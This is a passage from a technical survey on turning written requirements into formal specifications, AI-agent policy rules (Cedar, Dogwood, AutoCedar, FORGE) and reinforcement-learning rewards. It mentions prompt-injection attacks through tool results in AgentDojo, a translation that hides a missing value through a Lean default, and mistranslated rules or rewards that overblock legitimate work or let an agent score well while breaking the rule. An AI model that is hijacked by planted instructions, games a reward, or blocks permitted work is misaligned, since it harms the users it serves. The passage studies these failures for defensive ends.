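3. A solver ensures that both languages can express every seed, but that no seed has the same structure in both.
4. The model writes 10 specifications in each language, and the solver looks for equivalent pairs across them.

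For the seed p → q, one language might have a block "p → …" with one gap to fill and a block "q". The other might have a block "… → …" with two gaps and separate blocks for p and q. The formula then has two parts in the first language and three in the second, so the model can't produce one version by swapping the words of the other.

In HumanEval/135, let D(i) mean that i is a valid index from 1 upwards and that the element at i is smaller than the one before it. The answer r should be the largest such index, or −1 if there is none:

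- **Correct:** (D(r), and every i with D(i) is at most r), or (r = −1, and no i has D(i)).
- **Common error:** (D(r), and every i with D(i) is at most r), or r = −1.

The common error omits the condition on when −1 is allowed. Dividing the seeds into two groups and building a language from each didn't help. The model wrote seven correct specifications in one language and none in the other, so the correct ones had nothing to match, while the common error appeared in both languages and passed. Contrapuntal languages use all the seeds, so both contained fragments that limit when −1 is allowed. The model then wrote correct specifications in both, and the solver matched them.

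The next table gives the percentage of accepted specifications that allowed all the correct outputs and caught every buggy program. In the round-trip method, a model translates a specification into English and back, and a solver checks that the two formal versions are equivalent.

| Benchmark and model | Round trip | Voting | Contrapuntal languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+, GPT-5.4 mini | 23.8 | 35.6 | 43.5 |
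| HumanEval+, Qwen3.6-Flash without reasoning | 53.6 | 58.8 | 68.5 |
| HumanEval+, Qwen3.6-Flash with reasoning | 70.6 | 62.7 | 68.8 |
| LiveCodeBench, GPT-5.4 mini | 10.8 | 26.4 | 50.4 |
| LiveCodeBench, Qwen3.6-Flash without reasoning | 32.6 | 43.7 | 55.6 |
| LiveCodeBench, Qwen3.6-Flash with reasoning | 41.1 | 57.9 | 63.9 |

The method usually beats the alternatives, but at least 31% of the specifications it accepts still fall short. It also accepts a specification for only 30% of HumanEval+ tasks and 9% of LiveCodeBench tasks, and uses about 1.4 times as many tokens as voting.

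The two new languages reduce shared errors but don't eliminate them. Among pairs of wrong specifications for HumanEval+, 25.2% were equivalent when the model wrote both in one ordinary language, compared with 21.9% when it used the two new ones. On LiveCodeBench, the share fell from 10.1% to 5.7%. Both new languages come from the same seeds, and in most cases where the method accepted a wrong specification, none of the seeds were correct.

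Disagreement between the languages can also reveal an ambiguous requirement. The task in HumanEval/154 is to check whether a word, or any rotation of it, occurs inside another word, but the description doesn't explicitly cover an empty word. In one language, 8 of 10 specifications required the answer "false" for an empty word, and in the other all 10 required "true". Ordinary voting missed this ambiguity because most of the direct translations agreed on "true". Whoever wrote the requirement can resolve it by answering one question.

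### Comparing clause by clause

*Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali, 2026) found that models comparing a back-translation with its original react too strongly to differences in wording. The paper's tool, Monty, uses a narrower check called *clausal coverage*. A model lists the substantive clauses of both texts and checks that each has a counterpart in the other. The model then gives a score from −1 (serious conflict) to 1 (full agreement). Monty averages eight of these scores and rejects anything that averages below 0.6.

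One requirement is that after an element is inserted into a Java list at a valid index, the value at that index is the inserted element. One candidate translation covered only indexes below the list's old size, but Java also allows insertion at the end, where the index equals the old size. The judge flagged the missing case and gave the candidate an average score of 0.525, so Monty rejected it.

Monty also runs the Java code against each candidate. The specification may be meant to find a bug, so Monty doesn't assume that the code is correct. It keeps the best-scoring candidate that the code satisfies and the best-scoring one that the code violates, then looks for an input on which they differ. In the list example, the two candidates differed only when the inserted element was null, so Monty would ask the programmer about that case.

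Liu and colleagues tested Monty on 541 tasks from 22 Java classes. On the main set of 416 tasks, Qwen2.5-Coder's first translation was correct for 75.0% of tasks, while 91.6% of the translations Monty returned were correct. The model solved only slightly more tasks with Monty (75.7%), so the improvement came mainly from withholding doubtful answers. On a subset of 96 tasks, Monty raised the share of correct answers from 88.5% to 95.6% for GPT-5.5, but only from 90.6% to 92.6% for Claude Opus 4.8.

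These requirements were fairly easy to translate because Claude Sonnet 4.6 had written most of them as descriptions of existing formal assertions. On 39 human-written requirements, 85.2% of the answers Monty returned with Qwen2.5-Coder were correct, but Monty solved only 59.0% of the tasks, while the model solved 64.1% on its first attempt. In all the tests, a program with access to the correct assertion stood in for the programmer.

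Monty did worst on 66 requirements that were deliberately wrong about the code. With Qwen2.5-Coder, it recovered only five of them, apparently because the model tends to write assertions that look true. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026), models given both a requirement and a faulty program wrote a well-formed specification that agreed with the requirement for only about a quarter of the programs. The faulty code misled the models more often than they wrote specifications that were merely too weak. A model translating a shop's refund policy should therefore not be given the agent's code.

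### A correct Lean proof that differs from the written proof

The same difficulty arises when a model formalizes a mathematical proof. In 2026 OpenAI proved that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up in finite time. It released a written proof and a Lean version. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares the two and identifies places where they don't match.

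They use their examples to argue that Lean checked a different argument from the one in the written proof, so a successful check doesn't verify every written step. They accept that the Lean proof establishes the theorem, and they don't claim that the written proof is wrong.

A user asked GPT-6 Astra to formalize in Lean an argument that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1. The argument relied on the factorization (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because it gives −1 at x = 0, where p(x) is 1. The correct factorization is (x + 1)(x − 1)², and the model used it to produce a valid proof. Lean therefore confirmed the theorem, which is true, even though the user's argument for it was wrong.

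The written and Lean versions of the Navier–Stokes proof differ more subtly. One written lemma bounds the first m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another function, while the closest Lean result uses m + 5. The Lean result is weaker because it assumes more. Elsewhere, the written proof bounds an effect of pressure using one measure of the velocity. The Lean proof uses a different argument to reach a different bound, which also involves how quickly the velocity changes in space.

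A reader who only wants to know whether the theorem is true has to check its Lean statement and the definitions behind it, which takes far less reading than the proof. But Lean's check isn't enough for someone who wants to use the lemma with m + 4 derivatives in other work.

Translating a whole text, including every definition and lemma, is harder still. Bastounis and colleagues recount that Meta announced a Lean translation of 26 mathematics textbooks, with about 45,000 verified declarations. One Lean user examined a book for which Meta reported formalizing 56% of the target statements, and could not find an accurate formalization among them. Meta had checked the translations for faithfulness, but mainly with other AI models.

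### Why no translator can always be right

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that a perfect translator is impossible:

1. **Lean's approval does not settle the meaning.** If a model turns "there are infinitely many odd numbers" into "there are infinitely many prime numbers", Lean will accept a proof of the new sentence.
2. **A faithful translator must sometimes refuse.** If a text relies on a number that doesn't exist, any translation that Lean accepts must have changed the meaning.
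3. **Whether the number exists can be a hard question.** For a polynomial p with whole-number coefficients, let n be the least natural number for which p(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers. Let r = 1/(n + 1). A textbook remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The algebra is elementary, but r has a value only if such an n exists.
4. **No program can always answer it.** For any computer program, one can construct a polynomial with nine unknowns besides n for which the equation has a solution exactly when the program halts on input n. The required n then exists exactly when the program runs forever on some input. This is harder to decide than the halting problem, which asks whether a program halts on one given input.
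5. **The difficulty has no upper limit.** Definitions that alternate more often between "for every" and "there is" lead to still harder questions, and no fixed level of the standard hierarchy of undecidable problems covers them all.

Therefore, no translator can always give either a faithful translation or a correct refusal. Bastounis and colleagues call this task "harder than any computational problem", meaning any problem at a finite level of that hierarchy.

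They also show how a model could conceal the missing number. The equation x₁ + x₂ − n = 0 always has the solution x₁ = n, x₂ = 0, so no suitable n exists. But Lean's function for the least element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. A translation that uses this function silently sets n = 0 and r = 1, and Lean accepts the result.

*From Dependency to Compositionality* (2026) discusses these results and accepts the impossibility proof. It also notes that anyone who compares the two statements can see the mismatch between m + 4 and m + 5 derivatives, even though compiling the proof doesn't reveal it. For ambiguous sentences, it proposes keeping several candidate translations and stating a policy for handling them.

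The proof only rules out a translator that always answers and is never wrong, so useful translators are still possible. Program equivalence is undecidable too, and verified validators handle this by rejecting some correct translations. A translator could likewise reply "I don't know", or it could write the doubtful assumption into the theorem, as in "if n is the least such number, then (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1". This theorem is weaker than the textbook's, but readers can see the assumption and ask for a proof of it.

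Ordinary requirements rarely depend on questions of this kind. A refund policy may mention "the manager on duty" when nobody is on duty, but a program can check that against the staff schedule. If the rules are LTL formulas about a fixed list of events, a program can also decide whether any trace satisfies them all. The worst-case theorem is therefore little help in predicting how often a model will mistranslate a refund policy, and the error rates in the experiments are a better guide.

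Such policies are often ambiguous in ways that computation can't resolve. The two managers meant different limits by R1, and both readings are easy to formalize and free of contradictions. A program can find a case where such readings give different results, but only the policy's author can say whether that case needs approval.

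## Turning an AI agent's written policy into enforced rules

After a shop decides which refunds need approval, it still has to make its AI agent follow that policy. It could put the policy in the agent's instructions, but then compliance depends on the model. A stricter method is to send every action the agent attempts through a separate program, called a *policy engine*, which checks the action against formal rules and allows or refuses it. Nothing the agent reads or writes can change those rules. However, the rules are translated from the written policy, and the engine will enforce a mistranslated rule as reliably as a correct one.

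### Permit and forbid rules in Cedar

Cedar is an open-source language from Amazon Web Services (AWS) for writing such rules. Each rule begins with *permit* or *forbid* and applies to a set of requests. A request consists of a principal (who is acting), an action, a resource (what the action affects) and a context (other facts, such as an amount). Cedar allows a request if at least one permit rule matches it and no forbid rule does, so it refuses any request that no rule matches.

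A *schema* lists the types, attributes and actions that rules may use, and Cedar's validator rejects a rule that uses anything else. For R1, the schema could contain the action *pay*, an amount in whole dollars, and refund requests with a yes-or-no attribute *approved*. The shop could then write:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"pay", resource);

forbid (principal, action == Action::"pay", resource)
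when { context.amount > 100 }
unless { resource.approved };
```

A single rule that permits a payment if the amount is at most 100 or the request is approved would allow exactly the same requests as the version with a forbid rule. But if someone later adds a permit rule for loyal customers, the single-rule version could allow unapproved payments over 100. The forbid rule would still block them, because it overrides any permit rule.

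The meaning of a Cedar policy is the set of requests it allows. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* announced a toolkit that includes a *symbolic compiler*, which turns policies into formulas for an SMT solver. The solver decides whether one policy allows every request that another allows, and if not, it produces a request that only the other allows. Suppose someone changes "> 100" to ">= 100" in the rule above. The change is sound, because the new policy allows nothing that the old one refused, but it is not complete, because the new policy refuses an unapproved payment of exactly $100 that the old one allowed. Cedar's designers kept the language simple enough for this analysis to work, and AWS has proved in Lean that the symbolic compiler is correct.

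### What R1 needs from outside Cedar

Cedar keeps no record of earlier requests, so the word "before" in R1 has no counterpart in the Cedar rule. The attribute *approved* takes its place, and some other program has to keep that attribute up to date. The rule enforces R1 if three things hold:

- every payment passes through the policy engine;
- *approved* becomes true only after a manager has approved that particular request;
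- the agent cannot change the attribute itself.

When the engine allows a payment over $100, *approved* must be true, so a manager has already approved the request. The symbolic compiler can't check any of the three conditions. It treats *approved* as an input that may be true or false, and its results would be the same if the other program marked every request as approved.

If the manager meant R1 as a cap on the total, the request would need another attribute, *paid*, for the amount already paid, and the rule would test whether context.amount + resource.paid exceeds 100. Even then, if the agent sends two $60 payments at once and the engine checks both while *paid* is still 0, both go through.

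AWS built a second language, Dogwood, which extends Cedar with conditions on what has happened in the agent's current session. AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) gives the example of an agent that approves and denies the same insurance claim within seconds, although each call would pass if checked on its own.

An example in AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* is close to R1. A refund of more than $500 needs a supervisor's approval for that charge within the last 30 minutes. The Dogwood rule forbids the refund unless the session's history contains a positive response to an approval request with the same charge number. R1 has no time limit, and a shop could omit the limit from its Dogwood rule. But Dogwood checks only the current session, so if a manager approves a refund overnight and the customer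 returns in a new session, the rule blocks a payment that R1 allows.

Adding memory also means giving up Cedar's analysis tools. According to InfoQ (2026), they don't work on temporal conditions, which is why AWS made Dogwood a separate language. A shop that moves R1 to Dogwood no longer has to maintain the *approved* attribute, but it can no longer use the symbolic compiler to check whether a rewritten rule still permits the same requests.

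### Rules that a policy engine can't enforce

R2 requires the agent to answer every request eventually. A policy engine can refuse an action but can't make the agent take one, so no set of permit and forbid rules can make it answer. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) traces its design to research that identified which safety properties monitors like this engine can enforce, but R2 is a liveness property. So is R4, which requires approved payments to go out, and an engine can even cause a violation of R4 by refusing an approved payment.

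R3 is a hyperproperty, so enforcing it would require comparing several runs, but the engine checks only one reply at a time. The shop can instead enforce a stronger rule about single actions, for example that the agent that writes replies may never read the fraud list. Blocking individual suspicious replies is riskier, because if the engine blocks a reply only when the customer is on the list, the missing reply reveals that the customer is on it.

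AWS lists other requirements that its engine can't enforce. "Act in the customer's best financial interest" doesn't refer to any particular action. Removing a Social Security number from a note requires changing a call, but the engine can only permit or deny calls. Dogwood can't refer to weekends or public holidays, and the engine can't enforce a daily limit across several sessions because each session has its own history.

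### Upper and lower bounds in AutoCedar

*AUTOCEDAR* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that translates written access rules into Cedar. Before a model writes the policy, the system fixes what the policy must allow and refuse. The paper's running example is a musician who shares an album through a web app. Band members and the producer may download any track, except that nobody may download a track under embargo. Fans may stream a track after its release. Everything else is forbidden.

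1. **Schema.** A model proposes types, attributes and actions one at a time. A reviewer, who can be a person or another model, approves or rejects each one.
2. **Intent map.** The model records which action each sentence concerns and how the sentences combine. For example, being the producer is a second way to qualify for downloads, while the embargo restricts everybody. If the text doesn't make clear whether its list of permitted cases is complete, AutoCedar asks the reviewer.
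3. **Atoms.** For each sentence, the model writes one short Cedar condition, called an *atom*. The symbolic compiler rejects atoms that allow no request or every request. The reviewer then compares a plain-English version of the atom with the original sentence.
4. **Bounds.** An ordinary program combines the approved atoms into a lower bound L, the requests that the policy must allow, and an upper bound U, the most it may allow.
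5. **Policy.** A model writes the full policy P, and the symbolic compiler checks that L ⊆ ⟦P⟧ ⊆ U for each action.

The upper bound ensures soundness and the lower bound ensures completeness, both relative to the atoms the reviewer approved. Without the lower bound, a policy that refuses every request would pass, as with the refund agent that pays nobody. When the text lists every permitted case, as in the album example, the program sets U equal to L, so the policy must allow exactly those requests.

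If a check fails, AutoCedar gives the model the counterexample and an instruction to tighten or loosen the policy. Vatsa and colleagues demonstrated this by removing the embargo rule from a finished policy by hand. The compiler found that the producer could now download an embargoed track, and AutoCedar sent the model an instruction to tighten the policy. In a real run on requirements for a conference-management system, the first policy blocked a reviewer from reading their own review. AutoCedar sent an instruction to loosen the policy, and the second attempt passed all 79 checks.

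On 100 tasks that came with ready-made bounds, GPT-5.5 met all the bounds in 84 tasks when it had one attempt, in 94 when it could retry with the verifier's raw output, and in all 100 with AutoCedar's instructions.

However, this last step isn't strictly necessary when AutoCedar calculates the bounds itself, because joining the pieces of the lower bound already gives a valid policy that meets both bounds. Most of the difficulty is in getting the bounds right, and the errors in the next experiment support this.

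Vatsa and colleagues compared AutoCedar with direct generation on 200 written requirements, each with a reference policy. Both methods used GPT-6-Luna and received the reference schema. AutoCedar's policy allowed exactly the same requests as the reference in 178 cases, compared with 132 for direct generation. AutoCedar finished 197 cases, and every finished policy met its own bounds, so the bounds were wrong in all 19 finished cases that did not match the reference. In 16 of them the lower bound included requests that the reference refuses, in 2 the upper bound excluded requests that it allows, and in 1 both errors occurred. In 17 cases, therefore, the policy could pass the check only by granting access that it should have refused.

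A model wrote these requirements from structured specifications, so they were more explicit than most real documents. The study also has no results with human reviewers, who might catch more of the wrong atoms or approve them just as readily.

In a second experiment, which used real requirements documents, each method generated its own schema. Vatsa and colleagues derived 316 requests with known correct decisions, encoded each one by hand in the generated schema where possible, and ran it against the policy.

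| Requirements | Requests | Direct: expressible | Direct: correct | AutoCedar: expressible | AutoCedar: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Course registration | 67 | 47 | 42 | 58 | 58 |
| Conference management | 41 | 17 | 16 | 31 | 31 |
| Health records | 208 | 189 | 51 | 181 | 179 |
| All | 316 | 253 | 109 | 270 | 268 |

AutoCedar made only two wrong decisions on the requests its schema could express. Its lead over direct generation depends heavily on the health records, which account for 138 of direct generation's 144 wrong decisions. There, direct generation's schema used generic resources and broad actions, so it could express more requests than AutoCedar's schema but lost distinctions that the rules depended on.

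### A wrong vocabulary passes every later check

The sentence about band members shows how a schema can lose a constraint. One schema gives each user a role, so the atom becomes principal.role == "band member", which lets a member of any band download the album. Another schema links each track to an album, each album to a band and each band to its members, so the atom admits only members of this album's band.

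The first schema cannot express the correct rule. The atoms, the bounds and the final policy all use the same vocabulary, and the symbolic compiler compares only requests that the schema can describe. It will find no counterexample, because that vocabulary cannot distinguish a drummer from another band from the drummer on the album. The earlier mapping of *approve* to *login* had the same kind of flaw. Only someone who reviews the schema against the original text can catch such flaws.

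In the published run, the model chose the better schema for band members but gave each user a yes-or-no attribute for being a producer. If "the producer" means the producer of this album, the policy is too permissive, because the producer of any other album can also download the tracks. The policy passed all seven checks. Vatsa and colleagues use this case to illustrate a later correction, in which a reviewer objects, the model adds a producer to each album, and only the affected sentence goes back for review.

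### What a block rate measures

In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) translated an 88-rule policy for agents that work with medical records. Hong and colleagues had created the policy for an earlier experiment and programmed 23 of its rules by hand. Mondl, Maisel and Brock had Gemini 3 Pro write the rules in Cedar, used Cedar's tools to check for errors such as contradictions, and had another model judge whether the rules matched the policy's text.

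Mondl and colleagues then replayed recorded agent runs and counted how many the Cedar rules would have blocked. These are the results for ordinary, non-adversarial tasks in which the agent tried to write to a medical record:

| Agent's tools in the recorded run | Runs with a write | Blocked by Cedar |
|---|---|---|
| Raw web requests | 89 | 89 |
| Specific tools for each operation | 84 | 79 |
| Specific tools and the hand-coded rules | 86 | 85 |

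Mondl and colleagues attribute the high rates to wider coverage. No run in the last row broke a hand-coded rule, so they conclude that the 85 blocked runs violated other parts of the policy. But the block rate includes both correct and incorrect refusals. A single rule that forbids all writes would have blocked all 259 runs in the table, compared with 253 for the Cedar policy.

The counts for individual rules also suggest that the rules are too strict. The two that fired most often, 416 times each, require the agent to restate who the patient is and to get confirmation before a write. Cedar can't store whether a confirmation took place, so the surrounding program has to supply that fact. If the program never supplied it, or if the recorded tasks had nobody who could confirm, these rules would block every write, including correct ones.

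Mondl and colleagues' figures also contradict their statement that Cedar can't block a run without a write. With the specific tools, Cedar blocked 173 of the 300 ordinary runs, including 94 that contained no write.

Some of the blocks also came from rules outside the translated policy. Of the 29 rules that fired, 14 were ones that Claude Opus 4.7 had transcribed into Cedar from the code of Hong and colleagues' server to make the comparison fair.

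To distinguish wide coverage from excessive strictness, experts would have to label individual actions as permitted or forbidden under the 88 written rules. The study could then report what share of the forbidden actions the policy blocks and what share of the permitted ones it allows. Paired runs would make the test more precise. In one, the agent asks for confirmation, gets it and writes to the record, and in the other it writes without asking. A policy that blocks both runs is too strict, and one that allows both doesn't enforce the confirmation rule. The study should also run the agent under live enforcement, because an agent whose action is refused may go back and ask for the missing confirmation, which a replay can't show.

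### Datalog rules traced to their clauses

Palumbo and colleagues do measure both sides. Their system, FORGE, records an agent's messages, tool calls and results in a graph that shows which events may have influenced which others. Its rules are in Datalog, a database language that derives new facts from known ones. R1 could look like this:

```
Deny(a) :- Payment(a, request, amount), amount > 100,
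           not Approved(request).
```

The rule denies action *a* if *a* is a payment of more than $100 for a request with no recorded approval. Datalog rules can also refer to themselves, so they can track secret data through any number of steps.

One experiment used AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests whether instructions hidden in tool results can hijack an agent. In all four setups below, the agent also saw the user's request again after each batch of tool results.

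| Enforcement | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks scored as successful |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 14.1% |
| Only tools that a model selected for the task | 73.4% | 3.1% |
| No consequential actions after reading untrusted text | 33.2% | 0.6% |
| Checks on where each argument came from | 62.5% | 0.9% |

The last two policies protect about equally well, but the last one lets the agent complete nearly twice as many ordinary tasks. Attack figures alone would not have shown this difference. The attacks that still had an effect under these two policies all worked through the agent's final text, which FORGE doesn't check.

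FORGE can also translate a written policy into Datalog rules. A model splits the text into numbered requirements, and each rule names the requirement it implements. This reveals missing rules and rules that match no requirement. A model that hasn't seen the policy also translates the rules back into natural language. Finally, a model judges actions from recorded runs against the written policy, and the pipeline revises the rules until their decisions match the model's judgments.

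Palumbo and colleagues translated an airline's customer-service policy this way five times and tested each version in 15 trials on new tasks. A hand-written policy succeeded in all 15. Two of the translations matched it, and the others succeeded in 14, 13 and 10.

Seven of the eight failures were cancellations that the rules wrongly blocked. The airline allows a cancellation if the ticket is in business class, the customer booked within the last 24 hours, the airline cancelled the flight, or the customer has insurance and a covered reason. The main error was requiring a covered reason for every cancellation, when the policy requires one only for cancellations that rely on insurance.

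Tracing couldn't detect this because the faulty rule did correspond to a clause of the policy. The comparison with the judge didn't detect it either, because the recorded runs contained only three attempts to cancel and the judge classified all three as violations. A rule against all cancellations would therefore have matched the judge's verdict every time. The sample needed at least one cancellation that the policy permits.

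Task success has the opposite weakness, since it can miss rules that are too loose. In 17 trials of the benchmark's retail tasks without FORGE, agents looked up products before identifying the customer, which the policy forbids. Thirteen of those trials still received full marks.

### Checkers proved against a Lean specification

Some checks need ordinary program code, which could contain errors. *interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026) has a model write a specification of each rule in Lean, a program that checks the rule, and a proof that the program always agrees with the specification. One example is the rule that a refund must go to the original payment method or a gift card. With that proof, people have to review only the specification. Cedar and FORGE don't need such a proof because their engines run the reviewed rules directly.

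The proof does not cover whether the checker receives the right facts. The interwhen system reads the arguments of tool calls directly and uses a small model to extract other values from the user's messages. Bhat and colleagues found no errors in 14,587 tool calls or in 398 extracted values. But if a value is missing, the checker gives no verdict and the agent continues. For R1, a shop would want a missing value to block the payment.

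Bhat and colleagues tested Qwen3-30B on customer-service tasks for a telecom company:

| Checkers | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 32.2% |
| From the written policy | 42.1% |
| Also from errors in recorded runs | 71.1% |
| Also from each user's request | 87.7% |
| The last set, with Lean proofs | 83.8% |

The first four rows use Python checkers. The checkers in the fourth row, which people validated by hand, did slightly better than the proved ones.

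Most of the improvement came from checks that weren't in the written policy. For instance, the policy allowed the agent to add at most 2 GB of data, but the tasks required exactly 2 GB. A faithful translation of the policy would have kept that mistake.

On a different benchmark, one rule warned against calling tools before obtaining the necessary information. The checkers interpreted such vague rules cautiously, and the agent became less helpful on tasks it could have completed safely.

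### Services that turn prose into policies

Companies can already buy this kind of translation. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced in March that customers could write policies in ordinary language and have the service convert them to Cedar. AWS later added translation to Dogwood. The service splits a document into single rules, sets aside those that Dogwood can't express, and translates the rest. Dogwood's tools then check the syntax and names, and send any errors back for another attempt. AWS warns that these checks don't confirm that a policy means what its author intended, so the service returns each policy next to its source sentence for someone to review.

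In one of AWS's examples, a bank wants to block a transfer if it would bring the total transferred in the past 12 hours above $50,000. A reviewer has to notice that the generated rule adds up all attempted transfers, including those the engine refused. If the agent tries to transfer $60,000 and the engine refuses, the rule will also block a $10 transfer an hour later, although no money has moved. AWS calls this the safer reading, and it does protect the bank's money, but the customer can't make any transfer for the rest of the 12 hours. AWS advises authors to state whether a limit applies to attempts or to completed transfers.

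AWS's description of the translation process gives no error rate. The closest published figures, such as the 66% for direct generation and 89% for AutoCedar, come from research systems. Vatsa and colleagues also cite an earlier round-trip test of access policies, in which 45.8% of the results from non-reasoning models and 93.7% of those from reasoning models were equivalent to the originals.

A shop can estimate the error rate for its own policy before enforcing it. AWS's *Temporal policies* describes a log-only mode, which records what a policy would decide without blocking anything. Someone who knows the refund policy can then label a sample of the refusals as right or wrong. They should also label a sample of the allowed payments, because payments that the rules wrongly allowed won't be among the refusals.

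## Turning temporal rules into rewards

A policy engine can stop the refund agent from overpaying, but it can't make the agent answer a customer, as R2 requires, though training might. In *reinforcement learning*, a program tries actions, receives a number called a *reward* after each one, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. To teach the agent R2 this way, a shop has to translate the rule into rewards. If the translation is wrong, the agent can earn the highest possible reward while breaking the rule.

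### Decision processes, policies and reward machines

The theory models the agent's surroundings as a *Markov decision process* (MDP). An MDP has finitely many states, including one initial state, and finitely many actions. The probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′ is P(s, a, s′). A *policy* chooses each action, possibly at random, based on everything that has happened so far. The learner knows the states and actions but not the probabilities, so it has to explore.

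A reward function assigns a number to each step. There are two common ways to combine the rewards r₀, r₁, r₂, … of an endless run:

- **Discounted reward** is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Later rewards count for less.
- **Limit-average reward** is the value that the average of the first t rewards approaches as t grows.

The value of a policy is its expected reward under the chosen measure. If the objective is a temporal rule, the value is the probability that the policy's run satisfies the rule.

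An ordinary reward function has no memory, so it can't distinguish an approved payment from an unapproved one unless the current MDP state records the approval. A *reward machine* adds memory through a finite set of its own states. It changes state after each step of the MDP and gives a reward that depends on both the step and the machine's current state.

*A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) defines when such a translation is correct. The translator takes the states, the actions, the rule, and labels showing which events hold in each state. The translation is *optimality-preserving* if every policy that is best for the new objective is also best for the original rule, whatever the transition probabilities are.

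The last condition matters because the designer has to choose the rewards before anyone knows the probabilities. A designer who knew them could calculate a best policy and reward the agent for following it. The definition resembles soundness but applies only to the best policies. Some policies that were best under the rule may no longer be best under the new objective.

### Why discounted rewards can't express "eventually"

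The simplest liveness rule is F goal, a *reachability* rule that requires the agent to reach a goal at some point. The obvious translation gives a reward of 1 when the agent first reaches the goal. A run that reaches it at step k then scores γᵏ, as Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*.

Suppose the refund agent has two ways to answer a customer. An automatic reply arrives in one step with probability 0.9, but otherwise it bounces and the system closes the request for good. A human colleague always answers, but takes 100 steps. With γ = 0.99, the scores are:

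| Route | Probability of an answer | Discounted reward |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic reply | 0.9 | 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.891 |
| Colleague | 1 | 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.366 |

The best policy for the rule is to ask the colleague, but the best policy for the reward is to send the automatic reply.

A larger discount factor fixes this case. The colleague scores higher when γ¹⁰⁰ > 0.9γ, which requires γ above about 0.9989. With γ = 0.999, the colleague scores 0.905 and the automatic reply scores 0.899. But if the colleague takes 1,000 steps, the colleague's score falls to 0.368 with the same γ, and the automatic reply scores higher again. Every discount factor fails for some delay, and the designer doesn't know the delay in advance.

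Alur and colleagues prove that no discounted reward works for reachability, even if it can depend on the entire history. Their proof uses an MDP with two first actions. "Direct" leads to the goal with probability p and otherwise to a dead end. "Wait" leads to a waiting state, from which the agent moves to the goal with probability q at each step.

1. Suppose that some discounted reward works for every p and q, and scale it so that each reward lies between 0 and 1. Set p = 1 and q = 0. Going direct always reaches the goal and waiting never does, so going direct must score higher by some amount ε.
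2. All the rewards from step t onwards add up to at most γᵗ/(1 − γ). Choose t large enough to make this at most ε/2.
3. Now make q positive, but so small that an agent that waits will almost certainly still be waiting at step t. Its early rewards are the same as before, and its later ones can add at most ε/2, so going direct still scores higher.
4. Lower p to slightly less than 1, by too little to change which action scores higher. Waiting now reaches the goal with probability 1, while going direct reaches it only with probability p. The best policy for the reward is therefore not the best for the rule.

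A similar argument works for safety rules. Alur and colleagues also describe methods that handle every LTL rule if a parameter such as γ is large enough, but the required value depends on the unknown probabilities. Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, calls existing methods with such guarantees impractical, partly because it is unclear how to set the parameters.

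### Average rewards and rules about labels

Limit-average reward does not penalize delay. For F goal, a reward machine can give 0 until the agent reaches the goal and 1 at every step after that. The average approaches 1 if the agent ever reaches the goal and is 0 otherwise, so the expected average equals the probability of reaching it. In the example, the colleague scores 1 however long they take, and the automatic reply scores 0.9.

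Swapping the two rewards gives a translation for safety rules. For R1, the machine gives 1 at every step until the agent makes a large payment without approval, and 0 from then on. The translation also preserves R1's weakness, so an agent that pays nobody still earns the maximum. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2025) uses a similar device in a practical tool. After a safety violation, the agent receives a fixed reward of zero or less for the rest of the run, so it can't make up for the violation later.

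R2 is harder because its automaton accepts a run that visits the state "nothing owed" infinitely often. Alur and colleagues prove that a reward machine can't express "b holds infinitely often" with average rewards if it reads only labels, such as whether b holds, and not the underlying states and actions.

For example, suppose a machine gives a reward of 1 whenever b holds and 0 otherwise. With probability 0.9, one policy makes b hold at every step; otherwise it gets stuck where b never holds. Another policy always makes b hold at every hundredth step. The second is more likely to satisfy the rule, but its average reward is only 0.01, compared with 0.9 for the first.

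A machine with memory could keep giving a reward of 1 for 99 steps after each b, which would raise the second policy's average to 1. But if b held only at every 10,000th step, the average would again be 0.01.

The same problem affects every label-only machine. Because the machine has finitely many states, it enters a repeating cycle during a long enough stretch without b, just as it would if b never held again. If b is rare enough, the average reward is therefore close to the average when b never holds again. That average must be lower than the average when b holds at every step, since otherwise the machine would fail in an MDP where the choice is between b always holding and b never holding. A policy that probably makes b hold at every step can then earn a higher average reward than one that is certain to make b hold occasionally.

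### A reward machine for a particular environment

Alur and colleagues left open whether a machine that also reads states and actions could do better. Le, Wagner and colleagues (2024) proved in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* that it can. Their optimality-preserving translation covers all *ω-regular* rules, which include every LTL rule and others such as "a backup runs at every even-numbered moment".

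Their example is a car that has to visit a petrol station exactly once. On the road, it can keep driving or go to the station, and from the station it returns to the road. A reward function without memory can't express this rule. A car that visits once and then drives forever gets the same long-run average reward as one that never visits, because a single visit doesn't affect an average over infinitely many steps. A reward machine with three states ("no visits", "one visit" and "more than one") can express the rule by giving a reward of 1 only in the "one visit" state.

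To build such a machine for any ω-regular rule, Le and colleagues first assume that the designer knows which transitions are possible, though not how likely they are:

1. Combine the MDP with the rule's automaton, so that each combined state records both the situation and the progress towards satisfying the rule.
2. Find regions in which the agent can stay forever and satisfy the rule by continuing to visit every state. With probability 1, a run that satisfies the rule eventually stays in such a region.
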